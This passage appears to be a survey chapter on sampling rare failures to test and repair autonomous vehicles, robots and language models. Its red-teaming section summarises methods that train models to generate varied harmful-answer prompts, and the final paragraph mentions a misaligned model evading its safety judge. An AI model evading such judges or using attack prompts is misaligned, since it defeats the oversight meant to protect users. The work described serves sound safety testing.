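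Long agent tasks are harder for methods that rely on importance weights. Yang and colleagues developed their method with autonomous agents in mind, but tested it on outputs of at most 50 tokens. Suppose the mismatch between proposal and model increases the number of runs needed by 1 per cent with each token. The number would rise by 64 per cent over 50 tokens and by a factor of about $10^{43}$ over 10,000 tokens. Switching from the proposal to the original model after a few tokens would stop this growth, provided the failure depends on what happens early in the task. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their formula to reasoning models and to conversations with a simulated user, but have not tested either extension.

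The weighted ensemble avoids the problem because the original model generates every token. But the ensemble can copy a dangerous opening only after ordinary sampling has produced one.

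## How are sampled failures turned into tests and repairs?

A failure probability can show that a system needs repair, but engineers also need examples of what goes wrong. A single worst case isn't enough, because fixing it may leave every other kind of failure in place. A sample from the failure distribution contains different kinds of failure in the proportions in which they would occur, so engineers can fix the common ones first. Looking at many failures together can also reveal a pattern that no single failure shows. RoCUS, for example, needed many samples to show that a robot arm succeeded only on the left side of the divider.

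Engineers have to sort failures into groups before averaging them. If the side-wind system fails when the wind is above 4 or below −4, the average of all its failures is a wind of about 0, which is safe. The averages within the two groups are 4.23 and −4.23, and both are failures.

### Failures of a commercial truck planner

Most of the driving tests described so far used simple controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies failure sampling to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Three of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, which supported the study. The planner generates long-range paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules and optimises it for safety and comfort. In the simulated test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, while noise distorts the truck's estimate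 of that vehicle's position. A collision counts as a failure.

The study compared naive Monte Carlo with adaptive stress testing (AST), which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure, and DiFS, which trains a diffusion model on increasingly dangerous disturbances. Severity is the square of the difference in speed at impact.

| Method | Episodes | Share with a collision | Running time | Average log-probability of the noise | Average severity |
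|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | 26 h 14 min | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | 5 h 32 min | −2,870 | 165 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | 3 h 53 min | −1,491 | 115 |

Naive Monte Carlo found no collisions in more than a day of simulation. By the $3/N$ rule, the collision probability under the assumed noise is below 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Collisions were therefore at least 20 times as common with DiFS. With the Intelligent Driver Model, the simple rule that controlled the cars in the intersection example, collisions occurred in 40.1 per cent of random runs.

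The table excludes the 1,000 episodes that AST and DiFS each used for training. This doesn't change the conclusion, because collisions also occurred in 87.7 per cent of AST's training episodes and 2.4 per cent of DiFS's.

AST's much higher collision rate doesn't make it the better method. The gap of about 1,380 in log-probability means its noise typically had a density about $10^{600}$ times lower than DiFS's, so practically none of its collisions would happen by chance, and they were also less varied. The collision rate also depended heavily on the training settings, ranging from 3 to 96 per cent in preliminary runs when only the learning rate was changed.

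Warner and colleagues report that the failures from DiFS were about as likely as ordinary Monte Carlo runs. This comparison is probably too favourable to DiFS, because each extra time step lowers the total log-probability. The total for a DiFS failure stops at the collision, while a Monte Carlo run continues to the end of the scenario.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for trucks on the road. AST and DiFS select noise to cause collisions, and the study doesn't use importance weights to correct for this. It also covers only one manoeuvre and doesn't account for how often trucks encounter it.

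The noise model assumes that errors along the road follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 centimetres per metre of distance. Sideways errors have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres plus about 6 millimetres per metre. Warner and colleagues treat this as the most noise that a safety requirement would allow, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That seems reasonable if errors are independent from one moment to the next. But a real sensor might have a small, steady bias in one direction, which independent noise would almost never produce, and a sideways bias caused the sampled collisions.

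### Grouping the truck's failures

To look for common patterns, Warner and colleagues applied *principal component analysis* (PCA) to 300 failures from AST. PCA finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most, so that a few numbers can describe each example approximately. Put the failures in a table $D$, with one row per failure and one column per time step, and subtract the average failure $\mu$ from every row. If the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ directions of greatest variation, then

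$$D^* = D V_k, \qquad \hat D = D^* V_k^{\mathsf T} + \mu.$$

The first formula reduces each failure to $k$ numbers, and the second turns those numbers back into a noise sequence. The researchers grouped the reduced failures with *K-means*, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps. They found three groups and converted each into a typical noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure".

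The eigenfailures caused collisions in every scenario tested, both the original and similar ones, though the paper does not report the number of replays. The first three components explained only 40 per cent of the variance, so a typical sequence can apparently cause a collision without most of the detail that distinguishes one failure from another.

In a related test, the other vehicle cut in 5 metres closer or 5 metres further away. AST caused a collision in all 100 episodes of each version. This is weaker evidence of a common pattern, because AST's trained policy chooses its noise in response to the situation and could have adapted to the new distance.

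The eigenfailures also revealed a fault in AST. A collision required the noise to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but AST unnecessarily shifted it to the right first. An engineer who treated the whole sequence as a description of the truck's weakness would mistake an effect of the search method for part of that weakness. Replaying the sequence without the rightward shift would be a simple way to distinguish the two.

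PCA can also mislead about which errors matter. Errors along the road varied more among the failures than sideways errors did, so Warner and colleagues conclude that they affect the outcome more. But a disturbance necessary for every failure doesn't vary among the failures, so it appears in the average $\mu$ and not in any component. The leftward shift is nearly such a disturbance.

The nine DiFS collisions were sorted by whether braking could have prevented them. A truck closing on another vehicle at speed $v$ across a gap $d$ must decelerate at $v^2/(2d)$ or more to avoid hitting it. A collision was classed as unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the limit of the truck's brakes. Four collisions were unavoidable, and the other five were failures of the planner. Ten other runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

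Engineers can use this split as a starting point for repairs. The five planner failures need changes to the planner, while the other four may need better sensors or larger gaps between vehicles. But "unavoidable" describes only the last moments before impact. On average, the required braking passed the limit 0.23 seconds before impact, while the warning based on time to collision came 2.24 seconds before. The truck might have avoided some of the four by reacting earlier, if it could have recognised the danger despite the noise.

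### Repairing a policy against sampled failures

Dawson and Fan automate the repair by sampling policies as well as failures. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters and $J(\theta, x)$ for the cost of running that policy under conditions $x$, with failure at a cost of $\gamma$. *RADIUM*, the later version of the method by Dawson and colleagues, uses two targets that mirror each other:

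$$\text{failures: } f(x)\,e^{-\tau\max(0,\;\gamma-J(\theta,x))}, \qquad \text{policies: } g(\theta)\,e^{-\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\;J(\theta,x_i)-\gamma)}.$$

The first favours likely conditions that make the policy fail. The second favours policies that withstand the $n$ failures found so far, and the density $g$ keeps them close to the original policy. The tempering parameter $\tau$ rises from 0 towards 1. The loop goes as follows.

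1. Draw a population of candidate policies from $g$ and a population of conditions from the input distribution.
2. Move the policies with several MCMC steps, so that they withstand the current failures better.
3. Move the conditions with several MCMC steps, so that they make the new policies fail.
4. Raise $\tau$ and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy with the highest target density.

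Step 3 is necessary because a repair changes which conditions cause failure. Suppose the side-wind system fails above 4 and below −6, and its controller can lean into the wind. Leaning by $\theta$ moves the limits to $4+\theta$ and $-6+\theta$. Practically all failures of the original system lie just above 4, so a lean of 2 fixes them all. But the repaired system fails below −4, and its failure probability is still $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. A developer who tested it only on the old failures would see no failures. A lean of 1 puts the limits at 5 and −5, which makes failures about 55 times rarer. To find this repair, the developer needs new failures from below the lower limit.

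In this example, a repair based only on the newest failures could revert to the original controller. RADIUM's loop reduces this risk because each round starts from the previous population and takes a limited number of steps, and $g$ discourages large changes.

Dawson and colleagues also state a theorem that, in the long run, the loop gives less weight to policies that fail more often. The proof treats the two targets as conditional distributions of a single joint distribution. That joint distribution exists only if $J(\theta, x)$ is the sum of a part that depends on the policy and a part that depends on the conditions. A repair would then change the cost by the same amount under all conditions. This is unrealistic, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

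### Held-out conditions and a small race car

In Dawson and Fan's tests on random conditions, the two baselines that missed many failures gave the same false confidence as in the side-wind example, because their designs withstood every failure the baselines had predicted. On drone formation, the designs from the sampling loop were substantially better than either baseline's. On the search task, they were slightly better than those from gradient-based adversarial training but no better than those optimised against random conditions. On the power grid, they made very high costs much rarer but made the grid more expensive to run even under good conditions.

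RADIUM's hardware test used a one-tenth-scale race car that had to overtake two other vehicles. A neural network controlled the steering and acceleration using images from a depth camera, with help from a path-following controller and a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions. Dawson and colleagues found failures in simulation, reproduced one on the real car, and repaired the policy using only simulated failures. They then tested the original and repaired policies under randomly drawn conditions.

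| Policy | Failures in simulation (1,000 trials) | Failures on the real car (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

The fivefold improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the last column, where failures fell from five to one. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap at least this large in favour of the repaired one would appear about 9 per cent of the time. The simulated drop from 44 failures to 6 is much stronger evidence that the repair worked, at least in the simulator.

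The original policy was almost certainly less safe on the real car than in simulation. With a true failure rate of 4.4 per cent, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 700 sets of 20 trials. Both papers acknowledge that the method can't find failures that the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable.

In simulation, the repaired highway policy avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. This may well be the right decision, but the task was to overtake, and a failure rate doesn't show whether a car has become safer by doing less of its task.

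Two other hardware tests were demonstrations without failure counts. In one, small robots following a repaired search pattern found opponents that had easily evaded the original pattern. In the other, a robot arm pushed a bottle aside without knocking it over. Both repairs were trained in simulation, and training the search pattern took 41 seconds.

### Sampling failures while driving

A planner can also use sampled failures during the drive, without changing its parameters. Wang and colleagues built one for their simulated intersection. Their diffusion models take 1,000 denoising steps, or about 25 seconds for 1,000 samples, which is too slow for driving. They trained faster models to imitate them in a single step, which takes 0.28 seconds. While the car is still far from the intersection, the planner repeats this procedure at every time step:

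1. Generate 200 sequences of sensor noise that are likely to cause a collision from the current situation.
2. Simulate them and keep the 40 in which the cars come closest together.
3. Choose accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from every position that the other car reaches in those 40 simulations.

Close to the intersection, where the models no longer apply, the planner reuses the last 40 simulations. It identifies which positions of the other car are still plausible and picks the most cautious acceleration that any of them requires.

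The new planner had 11 collisions in 130,000 simulations, and the Intelligent Driver Model had 29 in the same number. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the failure samples may not be responsible for all of it. The Intelligent Driver Model's collision rate is about what one would expect if the other car came from each branch equally often. If so, most of its collisions involved cars from the north, and the new planner must have prevented many of these. Yet the fast model is at its worst there, covering only 20 per cent of real failures, compared with 90 per cent for the slow model. A planner that used ordinary noise samples with the same cautious rules would have been a useful comparison.

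The new planner failed to complete the crossing within the simulation's 23 time steps in 86 per cent of runs, and the old controller in 87 per cent, so the collision counts leave out anything that would have happened later in those runs. The sampled failures are also out of date in the same way as the old side-wind failures, because the models learned which noise makes the old controller crash. Finding the new planner's own failures would require retraining the models.

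### Varied test prompts for language models

Developers repair language models by collecting prompts that lead to harmful answers and training the model to refuse them. Reinforcement learning can train a second model to write such prompts, but the second model tends to settle on a few that work. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used *generative flow networks*, which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to a reward. Their reward combines how natural the prompt is with how harmful a judge rates the answers. They then retrained the second model on the best prompts it had found.

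This target is similar to the tilted densities used for robots, so a less harmful kind of answer still gets a share of the samples. But these shares don't show how often users would cause each kind of failure, because the reward measures naturalness with a language model rather than with real users' prompts.

One test took prompts developed against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model, and tried them on ten other models. Plain reinforcement learning produced prompts that were nearly identical to one another, and they succeeded 98 per cent of the time on Gemma but never on nine of the other models. The flow network's prompts succeeded 85 per cent of the time on Gemma and between 23 and 77 per cent of the time on the others, so they had exposed weaknesses that many models share.

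Lee and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Gemma for each method to refuse 1,024 of that method's prompts. The copy trained on the flow network's prompts best resisted prompts from the other reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the other copies could withstand the flow network's prompts. The results depend on the judge, and they note that actual harm is often subjective and depends on context.

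Flow networks can also settle on a few easy kinds of failure. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a loop much like Dawson and Fan's. It periodically trains the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarts the prompt-writing model from scratch. The old prompts no longer earn a high reward, so the prompt-writing model has to find new ones. The variety of prompts stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the extra training added only 6 per cent to the running time.

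The final repair uses prompts from all the rounds, so it doesn't fix only the newest failures. On four models with up to 7 billion parameters, it raised the average share of test prompts that produced no harmful answer to 99.7 per cent, compared with 91.0 per cent for a flow network without the loop. Prompts found on the smallest of these models also helped protect nine larger ones.

A cross-test is more informative than these averages, which pool test prompts from all the methods compared, including the loop. A model repaired with the ordinary flow network's prompts still gave harmful answers to 31.28 per cent of the loop's prompts, while a model repaired with the loop's prompts gave harmful answers to 0.07 per cent of the flow network's. A model that rarely fails on one sampler's prompts can therefore still fail often on another's.

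*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) makes the training more reliable. A flow network normally has to estimate the normalising constant of its target, and a bad estimate can make it settle on a few prompts. This version compares pairs of prompts and requires the ratio of their probabilities to match the ratio of their rewards, so the constant cancels, as it does in the Metropolis acceptance ratio. The method also rejects gibberish, which judges sometimes score fairly highly. It found 134 distinct prompts, compared with 17 for the earlier flow network, and had a success rate of 92 per cent.

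### Testing again after a repair

After a repair, the old sampler can be as misleading as the old failures. Suppose a tester measures the side-wind system with a lean of 2 using the original proposal, the bell curve centred on 4. About 23 of 1,000 draws will be failures with winds above 6, and the estimated failure probability will be about $10^{-9}$. This estimate is about 32,000 times too low, because the proposal almost never produces the failures at winds below −4. The tester therefore has to restart the sampler's search on the repaired system.

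Randomness can also make a repair look successful when nothing has changed. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) examines 536 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. The repair methods it tests give the agents feedback and let them try the whole task up to three times. Many of the successes came from the extra attempts rather than from correcting the original fault. If a system fails a task half the time, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one of three new attempts will succeed without any repair. A fair test would run the original and repaired systems equally often on the same tasks and compare their failure rates.

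Training on sampled failures can also make a system robust only to the kinds of failure in the sample. Dawson and colleagues warn that a policy will overfit if its training examples contain too many of one kind, which is their main reason for sampling failures instead of searching for the worst. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models, which can still fail after training to resist attacks when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training prompts that cover too little of the range of possible prompts. They used a diffusion language model to generate more varied and likely prompts, which made their models substantially more robust than earlier methods did.

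Even a wider sample of failures won't show how a repair has affected ordinary performance. Dawson and Fan sometimes got a lower average cost by optimising against random conditions than by using their own method, so they suggest training on a mixture of random conditions and sampled failures. Yun and colleagues found little change on six tests of general ability after their repair. But none of those tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of training it to refuse.

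## How can a sampler's answer be wrong, and how is it checked?

A rare-event sampler can return a precise-looking estimate that is badly wrong. Missed failure modes are the hardest errors to notice, because the tester calculates both the estimate and its apparent error only from the modes the sampler reached.

Suppose the side-wind system fails below −4 as well as above 4, so its failure probability is $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$. A tester who knows only about the upper failures draws 1,000 winds from the bell curve centred on 4. The estimate is about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, half the true value, with an apparent error of about 7 per cent. A draw from this proposal lands below −4 with probability $6 \times 10^{-16}$, so the tester never sees the lower failures.

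Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, analyse this example for a general threshold. They prove that the true relative error grows exponentially as the threshold rises, while the error calculated from the draws almost certainly stays modest. In their two-dimensional experiment, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the two failure modes. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, although the error calculated from the draws was mostly below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 per cent too low.

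### Right on average, wrong almost every time

The side-wind estimate is still unbiased. A wind of −4 has an importance weight of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, so a single draw below −4 in a batch of 1,000 would push the estimated probability above 26 million. About one batch in 1.6 trillion contains such a draw. These huge estimates are too rare for any tester to see, but they bring the average over all batches up to the correct value.

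The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is computed only from the weights of the failures in the sample. It is about 180 for a batch of 1,000 draws, whether or not the system also fails below −4.

Even the exact variance can be misleading. If the second failure region began at −8 instead of −4, it would hold so little probability that missing it would barely affect the estimate. But the enormous weights there would still give the estimator a theoretical standard error about 17,000 times the true value. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) handles such cases by bounding the error only for batches without extreme weights, then showing that nearly every batch has none. The tester needs to know something about the failure region to use this argument, because the draws look the same whether the second region begins at −4 or −8.

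### What each check can miss

With MCMC, the usual check is to start several chains in scattered places and see whether they agree. A common statistic, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992, is roughly

$$\hat R = \sqrt{1 + \frac{B}{W}},$$

where $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains agree. For the two-sided side-wind system with a penalty rate of 5, ten chains split evenly between the sides give an $\hat R$ of about 7, which is a clear warning. If all ten are on the same side, $\hat R$ is close to 1.

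With random starting winds, the chance of that here is about one in 500. But if only one start in a hundred led to the second mode, ten chains would miss it 90 per cent of the time and still agree with one another. This problem can arise when every chain starts from a failure found by the same search.

Repeating the whole estimate also helps only if some of the repetitions find the missing mode. In the earlier splitting example, one population in 32 contained a failure from the hidden side, so a tester would need about 95 repetitions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Repetition can even make the worse of two methods look better, because its rare, very large errors may not appear. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the estimates for a token with a probability near $10^{-10}$ were the most scattered and mostly far too low, yet they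 had the largest improvement over naive Monte Carlo in relative mean-square error.

A more flexible proposal distribution may find modes that a single bell curve misses. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions and chooses the number of components during the run. Its test problem has three failure regions, and the third becomes easier to miss as the threshold rises, because the boundary near it changes abruptly.

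Another safeguard is to draw some samples from the original input distribution. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the learned proposal and the rest from the original, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 for an even split. This limit covers the whole run, unlike the limit for the step-by-step mixtures described earlier.

In the side-wind example, if 1,000 draws were split evenly, about one batch in 63 would include a wind below −4. The estimate from that batch would be about 30 times the true value, which a tester would probably investigate. The other 62 batches would show no sign of a problem. A tester would need about 190,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the second mode, so the mixture does little to find a missed mode, though it limits the damage from one.

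Testers can also plant a failure whose probability they know. For example, they could make the side-wind system report a failure whenever the wind is between −4.1 and −4. The estimate should then rise by $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. If the proposal is centred on 4, the estimate won't change, which shows that the sampler is missing that region.

Yang and colleagues' token events provide a similar test on a larger scale. Their probabilities are known independently, so researchers can use them to measure how often the method itself fails. At the factor-of-ten standard, the trained proposal needed fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo in 230 of 235 token tests.

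Planted failures are an imperfect test of a sampler because they may be easier to find than real ones. If a sampler finds all ten planted failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that it has at least a 74 per cent chance of finding another of the same kind. That result is much weaker evidence that it would find a failure where nobody thought to plant one, or one that the score doesn't lead it towards.

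### Guarantees and their assumptions

Without any assumption about where failures lie, no sampler can do much better than the $3/N$ rule for naive Monte Carlo. Whatever proposal the sampler uses, some region has probability $3/N$ under the input distribution and is no more likely under the proposal. If failures fill that region, $N$ runs will miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent upper limit well below $3/N$ therefore requires extra knowledge about the system.

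Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit that needs no such knowledge. They mix original draws into the proposal, so that no weight exceeds $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. If $\bar Z$ is the usual importance-sampling estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

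$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

The test simulated a car that must brake behind another. The starting conditions would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but it braked at only 3. As $N$ grew, the gap between the limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the standard limit from naive Monte Carlo.

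That faster rate doesn't help with very rare failures. With an even mixture and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about $17/N$, or 1.7 per cent for 1,000 runs. By this formula, the limit becomes tighter than the naive one only after so many runs that naive Monte Carlo would have produced about 110 failures.

Arief and colleagues get much lower limits by assuming *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if an input causes a failure, so does every input at least as extreme in all coordinates. They compute an upper bound rather than an exact estimate. Under their *relaxed efficiency certificate*, this bound may only rarely fall more than a small fraction below the true probability. The number of runs needed grows only as a power of $\log(1/p)$. The method has four steps.

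1. Collect safe runs and failures with any sampler, even one that misses a mode.
2. Mark as safe every input that is less extreme than a safe run in all coordinates.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures, then tighten its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside the marked region.
4. Estimate the probability of the remaining region by importance sampling, with a bell curve centred on the most likely point of each part.

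For the original one-sided system, one safe run at 3.9 would prove that every wind between 0 and 3.9 is safe. If negative winds are also known to be safe, $p$ is at most $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 62,000 runs without a failure to support the same limit. But if the system also had a resonance that made it fail between 2 and 2.1, the true failure probability would be about 0.5 per cent, a hundred times the supposed limit.

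In the two-dimensional experiment, the bounds always contained the true probability, which was as low as $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$, even though the method started from samples that had missed a mode. A second test simulated a car following another whose driver accelerated and braked at random. The upper and lower bounds were consistent with each other, but they couldn't be checked against naive Monte Carlo, which found no crashes. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to systems without this monotonic structure. Monotonicity would be hard to justify for a neural network that processes camera images, where a larger disturbance can cancel the effect of a smaller one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), a longer version of the work, proves the guarantee for the two-stage procedure but still requires a region that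 contains every failure.

The program's code is another source of extra knowledge. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with a solver that can prove how a program behaves on a whole range of inputs. In the paper's example, a fault can occur only when an input is at least 50, which happens about once in 176 draws. One call to the solver proves the other 99.43 per cent of cases safe, so the method then samples only inputs of at least 50. On suitable programs, this takes up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The tool handles only programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, so a driving simulator with a neural network is far too complex for it.

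Their interval also stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. If a tester calculates a 95 per cent interval at ten points during a test, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true value is about 19 per cent. Stopping once an estimate has settled is risky for the same reason, and an estimate that has missed a mode can settle very quickly.

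### The wrong input distribution

The errors discussed so far are relative to the stated input distribution. If that distribution is wrong, even a perfect sampler will give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. Rare-event probabilities are very sensitive to errors in the distribution because they depend on its tails, where there are few data.

| Actual distribution of the side wind | Probability above 4 | Compared with the assumed model |
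|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, as assumed | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.1 | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 times |
| Normal, mean 0.5 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 times |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom, same mean and standard deviation | 1.78 × 10⁻³ | 56 times |

An estimate of the standard deviation from 50 wind measurements has a typical error of 10 per cent, which is enough to change the estimated failure rate by a factor of four. Ignoring dependence can cause an even larger error. The truck study, for example, assumed independent noise, which practically rules out a steady sensor bias. Proofs also depend on their assumptions, and the MountainCar proof covered only cars that started at rest.

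Sinha and colleagues assume that the input distribution is known, so every failure lies in the modelled domain by definition. They suggest complementing their method with anomaly detection, which looks for unfamiliar inputs during use, and *distributional robustness*, which calculates the highest failure probability over all distributions close to the assumed one.

This second approach can be extremely cautious. The normal distribution with standard deviation 1.1 has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0097 from the assumed one. The worst distribution with the same divergence has a failure probability of about 0.28 per cent, nearly 90 times the original estimate. A tester can get a more useful range by considering only plausible errors, such as a wider spread or a steady bias.

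For language models, the corresponding uncertainty is about what people will type. Angell and colleagues tested fixed sets of questions and suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts. Their paraphrases had a large effect, which suggests that how those prompts are modeled would matter a great deal.

### A simulator unlike the world

More simulation reduces sampling error but not modelling error. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that existing methods don't provide a general confidence score for simulation results.

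Testers can check a simulator directly by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In a worked example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), 500 road runs contain 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4 per cent. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000, or 2.25 per cent, and fails the check. After improvements it produces 58 in 2,000, or 2.9 per cent, and the tester scales up to 50,000 simulated runs, which give a rate of 2.83 per cent with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. But the road rate has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the simulated rate is far more precise than the road data used to check the simulator. The check is also practical here only because near misses are common. For collisions that occur once in a million runs, it would take about a hundred million road runs.

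Some recent methods try to bound the gap between simulation and reality mathematically. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) measures the gap by the total variation distance between real and simulated starting states, $\varepsilon_0$, and between their responses at each step, $\varepsilon_T$. Over $H$ steps, the real and simulated failure probabilities can differ by at most $\varepsilon_0 + H\varepsilon_T$. In the intersection example, southern collisions had a probability of $1.45 \times 10^{-6}$ over 23 steps. For this bound to guarantee that the real probability is at most twice that, $\varepsilon_T$ would have to be below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ even if the starting states matched exactly, and no realistic set of measurements could establish this.

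A bound on the error in the score would be far more useful. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds how far the simulator's next state can differ from the real system's, with a stated confidence, across the whole range of states. If a tester could turn such a bound into a maximum error of 0.2 in the side-wind score, the true failure probability would lie between $P(X>4.2) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $P(X>3.8) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$. In a long simulation, though, small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the score.

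Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a way that stays valid however bad they are. For every candidate failure rate $m$, the method starts with a wealth of 1. After each real trial it multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - m),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Simulators help to choose the stake $\lambda$ before the trial. If $m$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The method rejects every $m$ whose wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values give a 95 per cent interval. A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but only real outcomes count as evidence.

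In experiments on synthetic data and robots, the intervals were 51.6 per cent narrower on average than those from existing methods, and 32.26 per cent narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. Some of those methods rely on stronger assumptions, such as a known limit on the gap or matched pairs of real and simulated trials. For rare failures, however, the number of real trials still limits the improvement. If no real trial fails, even the best stakes multiply the wealth by only $1/(1-m)$ per trial, so the upper limit on the failure rate can't fall below about $3/N$. Thirty successful trials therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 9 per cent, however good the simulators are.

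### A faulty judge

For language models, the judge's mistakes can be far more common than the failures themselves. Let $r$ be the true failure rate, $a$ the judge's *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless outputs it flags) and $t$ the share of real failures it catches. The judge then reports a rate of

$$R = a + (t-a)\,r,$$

the formula that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use to correct safety tests. Suppose the judge catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of $10^{-3}$. A true rate of $10^{-5}$ becomes a reported rate of $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$, about 100 times too high, and 99 per cent of the flagged outputs are harmless.

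If $a$ and $t$ are known, solving for $r$ gives the corrected rate, $(R-a)/(t-a)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates $a$ and $t$ from answers that people have also labelled, and includes the uncertainty from those labels in the confidence interval. This works well for ordinary benchmarks. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with error rates of 10 and 30 per cent needs about 200 human labels for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

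Rare failures require far more labels, because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. To measure a true rate of $10^{-5}$ to within 10 per cent, the tester must know the false-alarm rate to within about $10^{-6}$, which takes around a billion labelled harmless answers. A set of 100 would contain no false alarms 90 per cent of the time, and the correction would then leave the estimate unchanged.

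Feng and colleagues adjust the passing threshold for uncertainty about the judge, so that a model above the permitted failure rate should pass at most 5 per cent of the time. They found that practical tests performed much worse than an ideal test in which the judge's error rates are known exactly. Their main illustration uses a permitted failure rate of 25 per cent, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, so it provides little evidence about rates near $10^{-5}$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and judge labels with limits on how bad the judge can be. Even tight limits leave a wide range of possible failure rates when failures are rare. If the false-alarm rate in the example lies between 0.0009 and 0.0011, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$.

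People can work much more efficiently by checking only the answers that the judge flags. Ten million ordinary answers would contain about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms, so people could estimate the true rate to within about 10 per cent by reading about 10,100 answers. Importance sampling could reduce the number they need to read further by producing more real failures.

False alarms can also make a good sampler look bad. If most of the judge's false alarms are ordinary refusals, and the altered model seldom refuses, importance sampling will miss those false alarms and might give an estimate of $10^{-5}$, while naive Monte Carlo with the same judge would give $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$. A tester who used the naive estimate as the reference would conclude that the importance sampler had missed 99 per cent of the failures.

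Reading flagged answers doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses one failure in five at random, the estimate is 20 per cent too low. If it misses a whole kind of failure, the estimate leaves that kind out however many answers the tester samples. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge, in which case the missed failures might be the most serious ones.
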